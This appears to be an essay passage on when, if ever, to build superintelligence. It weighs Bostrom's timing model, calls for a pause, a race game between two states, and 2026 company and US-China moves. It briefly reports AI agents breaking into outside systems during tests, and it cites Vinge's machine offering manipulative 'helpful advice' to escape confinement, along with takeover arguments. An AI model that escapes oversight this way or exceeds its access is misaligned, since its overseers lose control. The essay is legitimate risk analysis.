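*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as war or disease, builds up for as long as we stay in a dangerous condition, while a step risk, such as launching the machine, comes from a single transition.

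Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a 2021 model by Binder that turns this distinction into a rule for when to stop waiting. It is like the earlier model of waiting, except that the machine's safety can improve continuously. If S(T) is the chance that a machine built after T years is safe, and h is again the yearly risk from other causes, we should wait as long as S′(T)/S(T) > h. This means waiting while the chance of a safe machine is growing faster, in proportion, than the other dangers are reducing our chance of survival.

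Bostrom himself compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His simplest sum uses lifespans. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful machine would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

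or when x is below about 97%. If the machine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. When he allows for waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless, so both favour an early launch. For many of his settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

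None of this supports the survival thesis, because Bostrom is counting years of life for people who already exist. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, but humanity survives those deaths. Someone with 40 years left to live faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%. If humanity's yearly risk of extinction is much lower, then under Binder's rule humanity should wait longer than that person should. Bostrom's simplest calculation favours building the machine even when the risk from it is 90%, and at that risk "extinction" would plainly be the better word.

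Bostrom acknowledges this limit in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that he had planned a second analysis, which would minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but set it aside. He also cites his own 2003 work, which found that very long delays can be best from that point of view. The forum essay does consider what risk humanity as a whole should accept, and its author was surprised to find that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble, though such risks are far below 97%.

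### The case for stopping

Bostrom's main opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). By his account, they regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but seem to favour building it after a very long delay. If so, they object mainly to the word "early" in Good's claim.

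The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent machine (give it aims that people would accept).

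The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) puts the case more bluntly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that you can't see your own hand. He says slowing to 50 isn't enough and you have to stop. The analogy works well against merely slowing down, since a slower car still goes over the edge. But stopping normally helps only if researchers use the pause to make the machine safer. The one exception in Bostrom's model is when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, in which case never launching is best.

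### Does rivalry rule out a pause?

Good's 1998 reasoning, with the missing steps filled in, has four steps: rivalry stops countries from pausing, someone therefore builds the machines before anyone can control them, the machines then take over, and humans die out as a result. If each step is equally likely given the ones before it, each needs a probability of more than 84% for all four to be more likely than not to happen. Extinction could also come about in other ways, but Good gives only this one.

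Cade had already argued for much of the chain in 1966, in a passage lukeprog quotes. A country that pays for such a machine will want to use it for major decisions. If the country restricts the machine's information, it gets worse advice, and if it doesn't, it has in effect surrendered itself to the machine. Cade thought a country led by a superior intelligence would soon dominate the world, and that this alone guaranteed that somebody would build one. But this scenario ends in a single world dictatorship with no rivals left, so rivalry can't also explain why people would then die out.

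Cade assumes that the country with the machine wins something. A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this assumption. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state's payoff is 100 if it wins the race and controls the machine, 20 if its rival does, 70 if both hold back, and 0 if the machine destroys everyone, including the winner. Let d be the chance that the machine destroys everyone if either state races. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each state's expected payoff is 60(1 − d).

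| Chance that the machine destroys everyone (d) | Race while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Both hold back | How sure of the rival's restraint a state must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 54 | 18 | 70 | no level is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 70 | over 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 70 | over 6% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | anything above zero |

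If both states put the danger at 10%, each does better to race whatever the other does, so each ends up with a payoff of 54 instead of the 70 it would get if both held back. Good's comparison of humans to lemmings suggests this kind of trap. Once the danger passes 30%, a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint is stable.

Mutual racing is also stable. If one state races, its rival does better to race too, as long as the winner has some chance of surviving and a second racer doesn't make the machine much more dangerous. Whether they race or hold back then depends on trust. If the danger is 50%, each state will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be doing the same.

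Verification can help even when both sides think the machine is fairly safe. If a state can detect its rival's cheating early enough to catch up, the rival ends up in an ordinary race. At a 10% danger, that race is worth 54 to the rival, less than the 70 from restraint, so cheating is no longer the better choice.

So rivalry doesn't make a race inevitable, but the conditions for avoiding one are demanding. Both sides have to believe in the danger, because a state that puts it at 10% will race even if its rival puts it at 90%. Leaders also have to care about more than their own lives. According to the forum essay, selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles. On Bostrom's figures, a ruler weighing 40 years of life against 1,400 would race against a rival that holds back at any risk below 97%, whereas the states in the table stop racing at 30%.

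### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. This is good evidence for the first step in Good's chain, because the signatories work under that pressure. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so they evidently think countries could act together.

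Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less hopeful about stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

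In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result isn't an independent check.

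Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to the idea that rivalry prevents all restraint, and six weeks of safety work may be worthwhile even if progress slows by only a few days. But it doesn't show that a company or country could delay for the many years Lifland wants without falling too far behind its rivals. Lifland himself would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, though he would go as slowly as he could without losing. In the game, too, a state does better to race if its rival is already racing.

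During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Donald Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he expects to gain by winning the AI race.

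In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow down. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

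A government that hears of its rival's accidents through an incident channel may raise its own estimate of the danger, but the channel can't verify that either side is showing restraint. As of mid-November, public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

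Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This bears most directly on Cade's worry about surrendering control to machines. Compliance would be hard to check, because an outsider could not easily tell an officer who considers each recommendation from one who simply approves them all. If machines became much faster and better at such decisions, both sides would also be tempted to reduce the officer's role.

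### From losing control to extinction

Even if nobody pauses, the machines might be safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, but Lifland doubts they can do so in the time available. In 2026 several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. These incidents count against assuming that machines will be docile by default, and Good's condition requires them to be docile from the start. But they don't show how an ultraintelligent machine would behave, because it might understand better what people want from it or be better at evading their control.

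A machine's good behaviour in tests would also be limited evidence that it is safe. In a 1993 passage that lukeprog quotes, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge imagines being locked up by people who think a million times more slowly than he does. He says that within a few years of his own time he could offer them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Good's 1970 warning about the off switch rested on the same worry about a machine's advice.

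Machines could take over even without rivalry between countries. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. So if Good was wrong about competition between countries, he could still have been right about the takeover. In that case, international agreement would delay the danger without removing it.

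The step from takeover to extinction is the weakest in the argument. Machines that didn't care about people might use up the land and energy that people need, as people have done to many other species. But keeping some humans alive would probably take few of such machines' resources, so even a slight concern for us might be enough. There are also bad outcomes in which everyone survives. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The story isn't evidence about real machines, but it shows that humans could survive in a future Good would have hated, and that giving machines the aim of serving human beings, as he advised in his 1959 lecture, might not prevent it.

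### Would the machine remove the other dangers?

Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He also expects the risk from other powerful technologies to grow. If he is right on both points, the survival thesis gains some of the support that Moravec's asteroid argument couldn't provide. But this reasoning assumes that the machine is under control and so already meets the docility condition.

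Less capable AI may already be changing these dangers, for better and worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and lists its use for bioterrorism among the serious risks. In the earlier model of waiting, a higher yearly risk from other causes favours building at once only because waiting does nothing to reduce that risk. If AI is itself raising the risk, slowing AI down could lower it, so a growing danger from AI-assisted weapons is not a reason to hurry.

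Amodei answers that other people will build powerful AI anyway, and that well-built systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. This is a modern argument for "survival", but it depends on rivalry, which also made Good despair. Good also valued the machine as a remedy for problems made by "microbes and men", while Amodei wants it partly as protection against other machines.

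People are still working to prevent nuclear war without an ultraintelligent machine. In their September agreement, the United States and China also promised to speed up work on communications for military crises, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. People are already intelligent enough to set up such a link, and it can reduce the chance of a war starting by mistake, though it can't stop a government that wants one.
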